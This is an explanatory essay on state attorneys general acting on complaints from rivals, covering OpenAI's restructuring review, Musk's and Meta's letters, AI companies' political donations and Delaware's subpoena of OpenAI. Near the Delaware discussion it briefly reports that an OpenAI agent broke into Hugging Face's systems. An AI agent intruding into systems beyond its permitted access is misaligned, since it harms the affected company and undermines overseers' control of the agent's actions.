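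Documents from the case supported Arizona's claim. In one, a Google employee wrote after the Associated Press story that "location off should mean location off". Google settled for $85 million in October 2022. The settlement alone is weak evidence, since the sum was trivial for Google and a defendant may pay that much to avoid a trial. A month later, however, Google agreed to pay 40 other states $391.5 million over similar conduct. Those states had also begun their inquiry after the press report, so the evidence against Google did not depend on Oracle.

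In December 2012 the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman announced that he had bet about $1 billion against the shares of Herbalife, which sells diet products through a network of distributors. He accused the company of being a pyramid scheme, in which people earn money mainly by recruiting others, and then pressed federal and state officials to investigate. *The New York Times* reported in 2014 that his team had paid advocacy groups that wrote to regulators about the company. Ackman didn't compete with Herbalife, but he would profit if its shares fell, much as a competitor profits when a rival loses customers.

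In July 2016 Herbalife agreed to pay $200 million and restructure its business to settle a Federal Trade Commission case alleging that most distributors earned little or nothing. Illinois settled for $3 million the same day. The complaint did not call the company a pyramid scheme, but the commission found enough wrong to require major changes. Ackman still lost money, because the market had expected worse and the shares rose, and he gave up his bet in 2018. He had announced the bet publicly at the start, so regulators could take his interest into account. Google could not do the same for the interests behind Hood's letter when the letter arrived.

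In the tobacco settlement, the companies that the states had sued gained protection from their smaller rivals. In November 1998 the four largest American cigarette makers agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. They planned to recover the money through higher prices, which would let companies outside the settlement undercut them. The agreement therefore included a model statute, which the states enacted, requiring each outside company to put money into escrow for every cigarette it sold. The required deposit rose to about 38 cents a pack before adjustment for inflation.

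The states had a financial reason to enforce the statute. The settling companies could cut their payments to any state that had not enforced it diligently if they lost enough of the market to outsiders. A state that was lax toward small companies could lose a large part of its yearly income from the settlement.

Supporters of the statute reasonably argued that small companies' cigarettes also cause disease, and that without escrow a small company might have no money left if a state later sued it and won. But most of the small companies had not shared in the four largest companies' decades of deception about smoking, and they had to set aside money for claims that nobody had brought. Some small companies argued in court that the arrangement amounted to a cartel. The federal appeals court in New York let one such case proceed in 2004 but ruled for the state in 2010.

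A settlement between several states and a large AI company could create the same incentive if the payments depended on sales. After Meta settled, it urged its competitors to adopt similar safeguards. The tobacco statutes show that a state can use one agreement both to punish a company and to adopt the rule that company prefers for its competitors.

### What five cases can show

| Case | Who prompted it | What was concealed | How it ended |
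|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi's investigation of Google | Attorney General Hood, with help from the film studios and their lawyers | Who had drafted the 2013 letter, and the studios' plan | Hood won on procedure, then withdrew the subpoena; no ruling on the merits |
| Microsoft | Netscape, Sun, Oracle and other competitors, alongside the government's own inquiry | Little of the complaint; Oracle's detectives, and Microsoft's payments to its defenders | Microsoft lost on the main claim in 2001; states seeking stricter remedies lost in 2002 and 2004 |
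| Arizona's suit against Google | A press report; Oracle reportedly helped | The extent of Oracle's role | $85 million settlement, followed by a $391.5 million settlement with 40 other states |
| Herbalife | Bill Ackman, who had bet against its shares | Not his bet; some of his payments to advocacy groups came out later | $200 million federal settlement and a restructured business; Ackman lost money |
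| Tobacco escrow statutes | The four largest cigarette makers, in a settlement with the states | Little; the model statute was part of the published agreement | Courts largely upheld the statutes |

These cases are enough to disprove a general rule that cases with a rival behind them are weak. The Microsoft case was sound on its main claim, and the evidence against Google in Arizona and against Herbalife was good enough to bring substantial changes or payments. Mississippi's case looks weak, but mostly because the subpoena was so broad and conflicted with federal law. Google would have had the same legal objections if Hood had drafted everything himself.

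We can't tell from these cases how often rivals prompt weak ones. Historians and journalists remember them because they were large or scandalous. The public learned the details of Project Goliath only because criminals broke into Sony's computers. A competitor's baseless complaint leaves no record if an office quietly throws it away or if it frightens a small company into giving in. Sound cases with a hidden complainant may also be missing, because a company that has plainly broken the law gains little by searching for whoever reported it.

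Five cases are also too few to settle the question. Three of them produced good evidence against the target. But even if only half of all rival-prompted cases were sound, three chosen at random would all be sound one time in eight, and these cases were not chosen at random.

Concealment is also an unreliable sign that a case is weak. The studios hid their part in Mississippi and their case went badly, but Oracle did not advertise its part in Arizona, and the evidence there held up. A complainant may hide because its claims are poor, or because it sells to the target or fears a counter-complaint. Concealment does the most harm when it keeps the attorney general, a judge or the public from allowing for the complainant's interest. In Mississippi, Hood knew who was helping him, but Google and the public had to find out from a file's properties and a stolen archive.

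## What happened when AI firms asked attorneys general to act against each other

The fight over OpenAI's restructuring is the most direct test so far of whether AI companies can persuade attorneys general to act against a competitor. Between December 2024 and April 2026, Meta, Elon Musk and OpenAI each asked California's attorney general, or both California's and Delaware's, to act against a rival.

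OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that outperforms people at most paid work, benefits all of humanity. It added a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money from investors. In 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of the business and give the nonprofit shares instead. Investors who put in $6.6 billion that October could take their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, the NZ Herald reported. A competitor that stopped the conversion could therefore have cost OpenAI a lot of its funding.

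Two state attorneys general were in a position to stop it. Rob Bonta of California supervises charities that hold assets in the state, and Kathy Jennings of Delaware represents the people a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Both are Democrats. They were applying charity law, not AI safety law, but safety was relevant because of OpenAI's mission.

### Who wrote first

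The earliest known request came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that does not sell AI products. In January 2024 it asked California Attorney General Rob Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit still served its charitable purpose. In a second letter that March, Public Citizen (2024) argued that if the nonprofit did not, the law required the state to dissolve it and transfer its assets to other charities.

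Both attorneys general had opened inquiries into OpenAI before Meta wrote to Bonta. Bonta said in October 2025 that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which puts the start in the spring of 2024 (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news of OpenAI's recapitalization plan (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Musk had sued OpenAI in a California court in February 2024, so Bonta's staff could have read a competitor's accusations before their investigation began.

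### Meta's letter

On December 12, 2024, Meta urged California Attorney General Rob Bonta to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. Meta argued that the conversion could have "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" because startups could keep nonprofit tax status until they began to make money (CalMatters, 2025). A charity regulator should consider that objection no matter who raises it. But Meta also develops AI models that compete with OpenAI's, and it supported Elon Musk's attempt to block the conversion in court.

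Bonta's office announced no action in response to Meta's letter. Two investigations were already under way, so the letter could do little to raise the chance of an investigation. It could still have made the investigators stricter, though nothing public shows that it did.

### Musk's requests

Musk helped found OpenAI, left in 2018 and started a competitor, xAI, in 2023. In November 2024 he asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who was hearing his federal suit against OpenAI, to block the restructuring, partly because the two attorneys general had not approved it. She refused, according to a brief by OpenAI (2026). Delaware also filed a brief in the case. Musk welcomed the state's investigation but complained that it had come too late, according to *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late* (Mealey's, 2025).

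In January 2025 Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to make OpenAI auction a large stake in its business. He was acting for big AI investors who wanted to bid, according to the Financial Times' *Musk calls on California and Delaware to force auction of OpenAI stake*. A successful bidder might have gained control of the company. The next month a group led by Musk offered $97.4 billion for it. An OpenAI spokesperson accused Musk of "lawfare", the use of legal proceedings as a weapon, the Deccan Herald (2025) reported.

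Toberoff had a point about the price. OpenAI's investors would gain if the nonprofit accepted too little for its stake, and OpenAI proposed to let financial advisers set the value. Competing bids would have been a better check. Neither office ordered an auction, but Jennings had already said she would look at whether the price was fair, and she hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to help analyze the deal. Her office examined Musk's concern about the price without giving him a chance to buy the company. The judge in the Microsoft case similarly distinguished competitors' allegations from the remedies they wanted.

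Musk also asked Bonta's office to let him and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, sue OpenAI in the state's name. California lets a private person, called a relator, bring such a case with the attorney general's permission. Permission would have helped Musk, since Gonzalez Rogers ruled that he lacked standing to seek remedies on the nonprofit's behalf.

The office refused on April 14, 2025, in a letter saying that the request did not serve Californians' overall interest and that Musk "seeks the charitable assets for his own use", according to MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025). It added that a relator generally has no personal stake in the case.

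Musk's lawyer replied that the California attorney general's office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if the nonprofit structure stayed as it was, Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. That weakens the charge that he was after the assets, but as the owner of xAI he could also gain from keeping OpenAI in a structure that made it harder to raise money. In June the office declined to reconsider and said it was replying only "as a courtesy", according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

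Turning Musk down did not mean siding with OpenAI. Bonta's own review continued, and OpenAI still needed him not to object.

### Complainants with nothing to sell

Other critics also wrote to the attorneys general that month. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations sent Bonta a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), which accused OpenAI of letting charitable assets go to private profit. Two weeks later, more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, published an open letter to both attorneys general, as Goldman reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (2025).

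The open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025) opposed moving control of AGI from a charity to a for-profit company. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, said he was worried about "who owns and controls this technology once it's created", according to the Associated Press' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025). Twelve former employees had also asked to be heard in Musk's suit, so the critics were partly on the same side as Musk, a competitor. But Musk had offered to buy the company, while the letter's signers wanted the nonprofit to keep it.

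In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control and cited its discussions with the offices of the California and Delaware attorneys general. Jennings's office also credited "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. In the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026), EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California civic groups, described itself as one of the driving forces behind California's investigation and OpenAI's retreat. Outsiders cannot tell how much any one person or group contributed, because so many were pressing for a similar result. OpenAI still disputed the argument against its plan, and in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta later in May, it accused the April petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

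### What the two offices secured

On October 28, 2025, both attorneys general announced that they would not object to a revised plan. OpenAI could turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. California's terms are in the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which both sides signed, and Delaware obtained most of the same commitments. The main ones are:

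- The nonprofit keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it.
- The company's senior staff will be available to meet California's office every quarter, and the nonprofit must give the office 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or mission.
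- The nonprofit and the company keep their headquarters in California, subject to the boards' legal duties.

No competitor is on record as asking for the last of these, which protects jobs and tax revenue in Bonta's state. He listed it among his gains alongside safety, and it is the clearest sign that his office used the review for its own purposes.

The committee already had the power to halt releases, and the agreement's safety terms mainly make that power harder to weaken unnoticed. The two boards could also have nearly the same members. When the deal closed, only the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, had to stay off the company's board, and one more director had to do so within a year. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the agreement "full of holes".

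Toberoff criticized both attorneys general for what he called a "hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI gave formal notice of the transaction only about two weeks before California signed. But the offices had been reviewing OpenAI's plans for more than a year, and the revised plan had been public since May.

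The agreement did not protect OpenAI from other cases. In November 2026, Bonta sued the company over cybersecurity incidents, according to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026).

### Looking for Musk behind the critics

While the offices were negotiating, OpenAI was trying to find out whether Musk was behind some of its critics. A party to a lawsuit can subpoena documents from outsiders without an attorney general's help, and OpenAI used Musk's suit to subpoena nonprofits that had criticized its restructuring.

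*OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reported that in August 2025 OpenAI separately subpoenaed Encode, an AI safety nonprofit that had helped draft SB 53, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home as he sat down to dinner. Calvin said OpenAI asked for all his private communications about SB 53. The Midas Project, another small nonprofit, and its founder each received a 15-page subpoena. OpenAI wanted to know who funded the group, when and how much, according to The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*.

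Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that Encode had sided with Musk early in the lawsuit and that OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He added that deputies routinely serve subpoenas and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin called the subpoenas intimidation and the lawsuit a pretext. According to The Decoder, Calvin wrote of Musk, "He doesn't fund us, and we've never spoken to him."

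OpenAI had reason to ask about Musk's money, since its defense was that he was suing to slow down a competitor. Calvin's communications about SB 53 are much harder to connect to a dispute over OpenAI's corporate structure. OpenAI's demand for every donor's name resembles New Jersey's demand to First Choice, except that it came from a private company. If OpenAI found any link between these groups and Musk, it has not made it public. A small group also has to pay a lawyer to answer a subpoena even when it has none of the requested documents.

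### OpenAI's own request

On April 6, 2026, three weeks before jury selection in Musk's suit, Kwon wrote to Bonta and Jennings on OpenAI's behalf, asking them to investigate "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk and his associates. His letter followed a *New Yorker* report that intermediaries connected to Musk, at least one of whom he had paid, had circulated dozens of pages of research on Altman. The material included interviews about an alleged sex worker, and one intermediary claimed that Altman's flights were under surveillance.

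Kwon also accused Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, of colluding with Musk, as Russell reported in *OpenAI asks AG to investigate Elon Musk's 'anti-competitive' behavior ahead of trial*. In 2025 Musk texted Zuckerberg to ask if he was open to "bidding on the OpenAI IP with me and some others", and Zuckerberg suggested a phone call, according to Gizmodo's *In Letter, OpenAI Reportedly Says Elon Musk and Meta Are Coordinating 'Attacks'*. The texts are evidence that Musk invited Meta to join a bid, but not that Meta accepted or had anything to do with the research on Altman.

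OpenAI stood to gain a good deal from an official investigation of Musk. He was seeking more than $130 billion, and an investigation just before the trial would have supported OpenAI's claim that he was attacking a competitor. Kwon also appealed to the attorneys general's interest in their own work, writing that Musk's attacks would "undermine the very successes that your offices achieved" in October, according to QOSHE's *OpenAI presses for investigation of Musk 'anti-competitive behavior' ahead of trial*.

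Bonta's office said it was reviewing the letter and declined to comment further. Neither office has announced an investigation of Musk or Meta in response.

Musk's suit failed without state intervention. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed the case, Michigan Public (2026) reported. According to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable mission. It also did not decide whether Musk had sued to hurt a competitor. Musk said he would appeal, according to The Decoder (2026).

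On May 6, before the verdict, EyesOnOpenAI, another critic of OpenAI, asked Bonta to revisit the October agreement. It cited trial evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged the company's structure by what they personally stood to gain. A competitor's lawsuit can thus give an attorney general evidence even after the office has refused to join the suit.

### Did the offices act for a complainant?

No competitor got what it asked for. Meta wanted Bonta to stop the conversion, but he allowed a modified one. Musk got neither the auction he wanted nor permission to sue on the state's behalf, and no attorney general announced the investigation OpenAI had requested. The October terms come closest to what the former employees wanted, since the nonprofit kept formal control. Public Citizen, another non-competitor, wanted the state to dissolve the nonprofit and did not get that.

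It is harder to tell whether the offices used what the competitors told them. California's agreement states that Bonta was "expressly and solely relying" on information from OpenAI. But lawyers write such clauses so that the state can back out if a company has misled it, and someone in the office may still have read Meta's letter. Charity lawyers would also think of the competitors' arguments about price and tax status on their own. Most likely, the offices treated the competitors as a minor source of arguments in a review they had already decided to carry out.

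That is reassuring about these two offices but a weak guide to others. Bonta and Jennings were reviewing a transaction that needed their cooperation, whereas an attorney general who receives an ordinary complaint can choose whether to look into it. Newspapers were following the dispute closely, and the competitors had signed their letters, so both offices knew whose interests were involved. A company that drafted a subpoena in secret, as the film studios' lawyers may have done, would leave much less for anyone to check.

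Politics may have made Musk's request easy for Bonta to refuse. In April 2025 Musk was working for President Trump, whose administration Bonta was repeatedly suing, so Bonta, a California Democrat, had little to lose by turning him down. A Republican attorney general who was friendly to Musk might have viewed the same request differently.

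## Does political money change which AI firms are investigated?

Musk, Meta and OpenAI tried to persuade two attorneys general with letters. AI companies also give money to the groups that help elect attorneys general, and Anthropic and xAI first did so in May 2026. A gift might protect the donor or encourage an office to go after one of the donor's competitors. Most research on political money and enforcement is about protection, but the most disputed AI case, in Delaware, is about a competitor.

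### The sums

Each major party has an association that raises money to elect its candidates for attorney general. Both set fundraising records in 2025, when the Republican group raised $29.3 million and the Democratic group $28 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Donors turn their attention to top cop races in midterms*. The Democratic group hoped to raise more than $50 million in 2026, with 30 of the offices on the ballot. The Associated Press' *Big money flows into state attorney general races* reported that the donors included technology and tobacco companies, which attorneys general might investigate. Ten current governors went directly from attorney general to governor, so a company that helps elect an attorney general may also be helping a future governor.

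AI developers and other big technology companies gave the two associations more than $2 million between January 2025 and June 2026, according to Moore's *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (2026), which draws on the associations' tax filings. More than half of the money arrived in the last few months of that period.

| Company | Democratic association | Republican association |
|---|---|---|
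| Google | $300,000 | More than $250,000 |
| Meta | $205,000 | $200,000 |
| Amazon | $280,000 | More than $125,000 |
| OpenAI | $200,000 | $75,000 |
| Anthropic | None reported | $250,000 |
| xAI | $25,000 | None reported |

The companies' $2 million equals about 3.5 percent of what the associations raised in 2025 alone. It is also small compared with the industry's other political spending. Leading the Future, a network that opposes most state AI regulation, has $140 million from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*). Most of its spending goes to races for Congress.

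Google, Meta and Amazon each gave equal amounts to the two parties' attorneys general associations in the second quarter of 2026. Equal gifts don't help either party win, so these companies probably wanted access to whoever held office afterward. Some donors may also want action against other companies. *Corporate Donations to State AGs Are Setting Records* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that businesses increasingly turn to attorneys general on antitrust matters, and an antitrust complaint is usually about another company.

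### Donors who became targets

The donors have still faced legal action. OpenAI gave the Democratic association $125,000 in March 2026, and in June a Democrat, Letitia James, led the 42-state subpoena against it. It had given the Republican association $75,000 in May 2025, and Republican attorneys general have since filed nine of the ten state lawsuits against it. Meta gave each group $200,000 in the spring of 2026 and agreed to its $18 billion settlement in August.

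xAI made the oddest gift, giving $25,000 on May 4, 2026 to the association that helps elect Democrats like California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. xAI had sued Bonta in December 2025 to block a law that makes AI developers disclose their training data. He opened his Grok investigation in January, and in March a judge refused to suspend the law.

Companies under investigation have the most reason to donate, so donors would face more cases than other companies even if each gift helped the donor a little. A high number of cases against donors therefore doesn't show that donations don't work. Measuring the effect of OpenAI's gifts would require knowing how many states would have sued it if it had given nothing.

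A gift could also help a donor by hurting its competitor. The timing of Anthropic's gift looks suspicious, because it gave the Republican association $250,000 on May 6, 2026, and Florida's Republican attorney general sued OpenAI less than four weeks later. But the gift can't explain why Florida and Iowa started looking into OpenAI, since both were already doing so in April. It might have made them more willing to finish their inquiries, though no public evidence shows that it did.

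### The Delaware race

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, ran for a third term in 2026. Her main opponent in the Democratic primary was Dwayne Bensing, a civil rights lawyer who said her office was too easy on corporations. In August a new group called the Statehouse Fund began a $500,000 advertising campaign for her, as Baker reported in *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (2026).

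The fund had received $525,000 from Public First Action, a national organization that supports AI regulation and opposes federal efforts to block state AI laws. Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors, but Anthropic reported giving it $40 million since February. That is half of the $80 million the organization said in June it had raised.

The advertisements did not appear to mention AI. One showed Jennings's lawsuits against the Trump administration as a boxing match. A voter could not have guessed from it that an AI company had given millions to the organization behind the fund.

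The campaign was large for Delaware. Jennings's own campaign had spent or saved about $475,000 since January, and Bensing's about $125,000. Another group, the Justice for All PAC, told Baker it was spending about $150,000 to support Jennings. The Statehouse Fund therefore supplied more than 40 percent of the roughly $1.1 million supporting her.

Jennings won the primary on September 15 with 71.2 percent of the vote to Bensing's 23.7 percent, a margin of about 40,800 votes out of 86,000. The advertisements could have decided the race only if they moved nearly a quarter of all voters from Bensing to Jennings, which is very unlikely. Jennings won the general election in November with 63.6 percent.

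The day before that election, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that the Delaware attorney general's office had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. A year earlier, the office had decided not to object to OpenAI's restructuring. Since then, a competitor's money had gone to an organization that paid for the attorney general's advertisements, which raises the question of whether the money led to the investigation.

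### Evidence for and against influence

Several facts support the suspicion:

- The fund spent more on Jennings than her own campaign had, and it began shortly before she had to decide how to respond to the Hugging Face intrusion.
- Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, so Anthropic could gain customers from an investigation of OpenAI.
- Jennings had cleared OpenAI's restructuring before the money arrived, and she subpoenaed the company afterward.
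- Her campaign knew that the fund supported AI regulation, since her campaign manager described it as "a pro-regulation group".

The last fact matters because an official can't return a favor she doesn't know about. It does not show that Jennings connected the fund with Anthropic before Baker's article appeared on September 4, but she could hardly have missed the connection after that.

Other facts point the other way:

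- Other states moved first. The August letter from 15 attorneys general and the subpoenas from Alabama and California all came at least a month before news of Delaware's.
- Jennings had criticized OpenAI before. In September 2025 she and Bonta told the company that they had "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children, according to AP News' *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* (2025).
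- In October 2026 she joined other states in raising safety and privacy concerns in the bankruptcy of Character.AI's maker, the State of Delaware News' *AG Jennings seeks consumer protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* (2026) reported. OpenAI is therefore not the only AI company she has acted against.
- Mike Houghton, a Wilmington lawyer who has worked for OpenAI, gave $246,000 to the Justice for All PAC, which also supported her.
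- Anthropic says that its money cannot go toward influencing any candidate's election.

Houghton's support is weak evidence either way. He said that he had done limited legal work for OpenAI but had no part in its negotiations with Jennings, and that neither OpenAI nor any related entity had given to his group. He has known Jennings for more than 25 years and supported her earlier campaigns, which is enough to explain his gift.

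Anthropic's statement is stronger, but it doesn't settle the matter. Suppose an organization has $80 million, half of it restricted to education and policy work. If it had planned to spend $40 million on that work anyway, the restricted gift pays for all of it and leaves the other $40 million free for elections. The restriction would be genuine but wouldn't change what the organization spent on candidates. Bensing made a simpler version of this argument when he asked why Anthropic hadn't given to a charity that stays out of politics. Jenkins reports that Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the organization Anthropic funded, and Anthropic's statement covered only the company's donations.

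The actions of other states are the best evidence against influence. All fifteen signers of the August letter were Republicans, and Anthropic had given their party's association $250,000 three months earlier, so anyone who suspects its money influenced Delaware could suspect the same of them. California is a better comparison because Anthropic is not known to have given anything to the Democratic association. Bonta had also cleared the restructuring and held written safety commitments from OpenAI, and he subpoenaed the company over the same intrusion. If he had enough reason to act without Anthropic's help, Jennings probably did too.

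The money and the subpoena may also have the same cause. Jennings's campaign manager thought that the fund supported her because of her "public stance on needing guardrails around AI". An organization that wants strict enforcement will look for candidates who already favor it, and those candidates will investigate AI companies more often than others, whether or not anyone pays for their advertisements. Public First Action has supported both Democrats and Republicans on this basis. Political spending and enforcement would then be correlated across states even if the money changed no official's mind, although it could still change who wins.

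Bensing may have had more influence than the fund. He said that Jennings was "cozying up" to AI companies and that OpenAI's new structure was less safe than the old one. A subpoena was a good answer to both criticisms, and Jennings would have had this reason to act even if Public First Action had never existed. Elections are partly meant to make officials respond to a challenger's criticism.

On this evidence, Jennings would probably have sent the subpoena without the money. OpenAI's agent had broken into another company's systems, and Delaware had a continuing responsibility for OpenAI that few other states shared. A small effect is harder to rule out, because the public could not tell whether the support had made her act a few weeks earlier or ask for more documents.

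### What would decide the matter

The office's records would help most. If her lawyers started drafting the subpoena in July, right after the intrusion became public, the August advertising can't have prompted it. If they had decided to leave the matter to other states and changed course after the advertisements began, the suspicion that the advertising prompted it would be much stronger. Emails or meetings between the office and anyone at Anthropic, Public First Action or the Statehouse Fund would also matter, as would the wording of the subpoena, because film-industry lawyers left traces in Jim Hood's letter to Google.

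If Public First Action published the accounts from which it paid the fund, readers could see whether Anthropic's restriction on its money held, but not whether Jennings felt grateful to Anthropic.

If an Anthropic model caused a similar intrusion and Delaware sent a similar subpoena, the theory that Anthropic's money bought enforcement against OpenAI would be much less plausible. If Delaware did nothing, OpenAI would have some basis for a serious complaint of selective enforcement.

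### Studies of federal agencies

Researchers have better evidence on federal agencies, which handle enough cases to compare. Maria Correia's "Political Connections and SEC Enforcement" (2014) found that companies that had long given to politicians and paid lobbyists were less likely to face an enforcement action from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices companies' financial reporting. Those that did face one received lower penalties.

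Connected companies differ from others in many ways, such as size and the quality of their lawyers, so comparing the two groups would prove little by itself. Correia's more persuasive finding is that it mattered who received the money. Contributions to politicians in a strong position to press the commission were associated with a larger reduction than other contributions were, and so were payments to lobbyists who had once worked there. Good lawyers alone would not produce that pattern. But companies chose whom to pay, and those that expected trouble may have chosen differently.

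"Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection" (Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, 2011) measures a related effect by comparing lobbying expenses from 1998 to 2004 with large frauds that came to light in the same years. Companies that lobbied escaped detection for 117 days longer on average than those that did not, and regulators were 38 percent less likely to be the ones who caught them. The sample leaves out undiscovered frauds, so the true effect would be larger if lobbying helped some companies escape detection altogether.

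These figures can't be applied directly to AI companies. A company that hides a fraud depends on regulators not looking, but the public already knew about the Hugging Face intrusion and the deaths that the states cite against OpenAI. Political money might do more for a developer that had concealed an incident, because the office would then have to decide whether to follow up a vague tip.

Merger reviews offer better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of donors with other companies, because a company can't easily choose which member of Congress represents it. In "The Politics of M&A Antitrust" (2020), Mihir Mehta, Suraj Srinivasan and Wanli Zhao found that companies received more favorable outcomes in federal merger reviews when the buyer or the target was located in the district of a powerful member of a committee that oversees the antitrust agencies. The result held up when they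 looked at changes in these political links that the companies had probably not caused.

The merger study measures political representation, not donations, so it provides little evidence about the effect of a $250,000 gift. It is more relevant to Posner's worry that state officials favor large local employers.

In "Flexing Muscle" (2005), Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argued that political spending can influence regulators without any exchange of favors, because it warns them that a company is willing to fight. An agency with limited staff will then prefer to inspect someone else. They tested this on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspections of privately run nuclear plants and found that the biggest political spenders complied less but faced less monitoring. On this theory, the Brockmans' $25 million for Leading the Future, which Moore reports, could make a small state office hesitate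 to sue OpenAI even though none of it went to an attorney general. Any such effect did not stop ten states from acting.

### What carries over to attorneys general

At federal agencies, a donor usually has to influence a politician, who then has to influence the staff. An elected state attorney general both benefits from the money and decides whether to sue, so donors' influence could be stronger in the states.

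However, a company that wins over one attorney general still faces the others. "Lobbyists, Bearing Gifts, Pursue Attorneys General" (Eric Lipton, *The New York Times*, 2014) describes an example. Missouri had joined several states in investigating the maker of 5-Hour Energy, a caffeinated drink, but pulled out after a lawyer for the company raised the matter with the state's attorney general, Chris Koster. Washington State sued anyway and won in court, so Missouri had withdrawn from a case that another state could prove. Koster might have had other reasons for withdrawing, but the lawyer's access to him clearly mattered.

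A Florida case shows how hard it is to prove that a donation influenced enforcement. In September 2013 Donald Trump's foundation gave $25,000 to a group supporting the state's attorney general, Pam Bondi. Her office had just said it was reviewing allegations against Trump University, his real estate training business, and it never sued. But Bondi had reportedly asked for the donation weeks before, and in 2017 a Florida prosecutor found too little evidence to pursue a bribery charge. New York did sue, and Trump settled that case and two class actions for $25 million.

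Both stories concern a company or donor seeking protection. Academic work on attorneys general has mostly focused on other questions. Colin Provost's "The Politics of Consumer Protection" (2006), for example, examined whether factors such as the ideology of a state's voters explain why some attorneys general join multistate consumer suits more often than others. None of these works tests whether a donation from one company makes an attorney general more likely to investigate its competitor.

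Close elections could provide a test of whether donations affect enforcement. Kris Mayes won the 2022 race for Arizona attorney general by 280 votes, so it was almost a matter of chance which candidate's donors had backed the winner. A researcher could compare the later treatment of companies that backed narrow winners with that of companies that backed narrow losers, then make the same comparison for their competitors.

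A study of AI companies alone, however, would have too few cases to detect an effect. Suppose six companies each backed one candidate in five close races, making 30 pairs of company and office, and the company backed the winner in half of the pairs. If backing the winner cut a company's chance of being sued from 10 percent to 5 percent, the researcher would expect one or two lawsuits in the 15 pairs where the company backed the loser and about one in the other 15. Chance could easily produce the same gap. Equal gifts to both parties, like those from Google, Meta and Amazon, would also spoil the comparison. A useful study would need to cover many industries and elections and count dropped investigations, which offices rarely announce.

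## Can courts separate abuse from enforcement?

A researcher can look for favoritism across hundreds of cases, but a company that receives a subpoena has to prove it in its own case. The company can challenge the enforcement office's choice of target, the official's motive, or the conduct of the rival that prompted the case. Courts apply a different test to each challenge and usually start by presuming that officials acted properly.

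### The choice of target

A company that claims selective prosecution argues that the enforcing office chose it for a reason the Constitution forbids. It can argue this without denying the violation. Most of the law on these claims comes from criminal cases, but judges reason in much the same way about civil enforcement.

The basic test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wayte v. United States* (1985). David Wayte refused to register for the military draft and wrote to the president to say so. An estimated 674,000 other young men had not registered, but the government pursued only those who reported themselves or were reported by others. Prosecutors had indicted 13 of the 286 men referred to the Justice Department when a trial judge took up Wayte's complaint that the government was punishing protest.

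In Wayte v. United States, the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 against David Wayte, who was prosecuted after he refused to register for the draft. A defendant has to prove that officials spared other people in a similar position and that they chose him at least partly "because of" a forbidden ground such as his speech, not merely that they knew protesters would be hit hardest. The government had dropped cases against protesters who registered late and had prosecuted reported men who never protested in public, so the Court concluded that it had treated all reported nonregistrants alike.

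This reasoning helps an attorney general who relies on competitors for tips. If Birch reports Alder and nobody reports Birch, the office can truthfully say that it followed up on every report it received.

In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court made evidence of selective prosecution harder to get. Defendants charged with crack cocaine offenses asked for the prosecutors' files, arguing that the government had singled them out because they were black. They offered a list of 24 similar cases that a public defender's office had closed in 1991, all with black defendants. The Court refused because the list did not identify anyone of another race whom the government could have prosecuted but had not. A defendant needs some evidence of that kind before a judge will order prosecutors to hand over their files, although the files are often the best place to find it.

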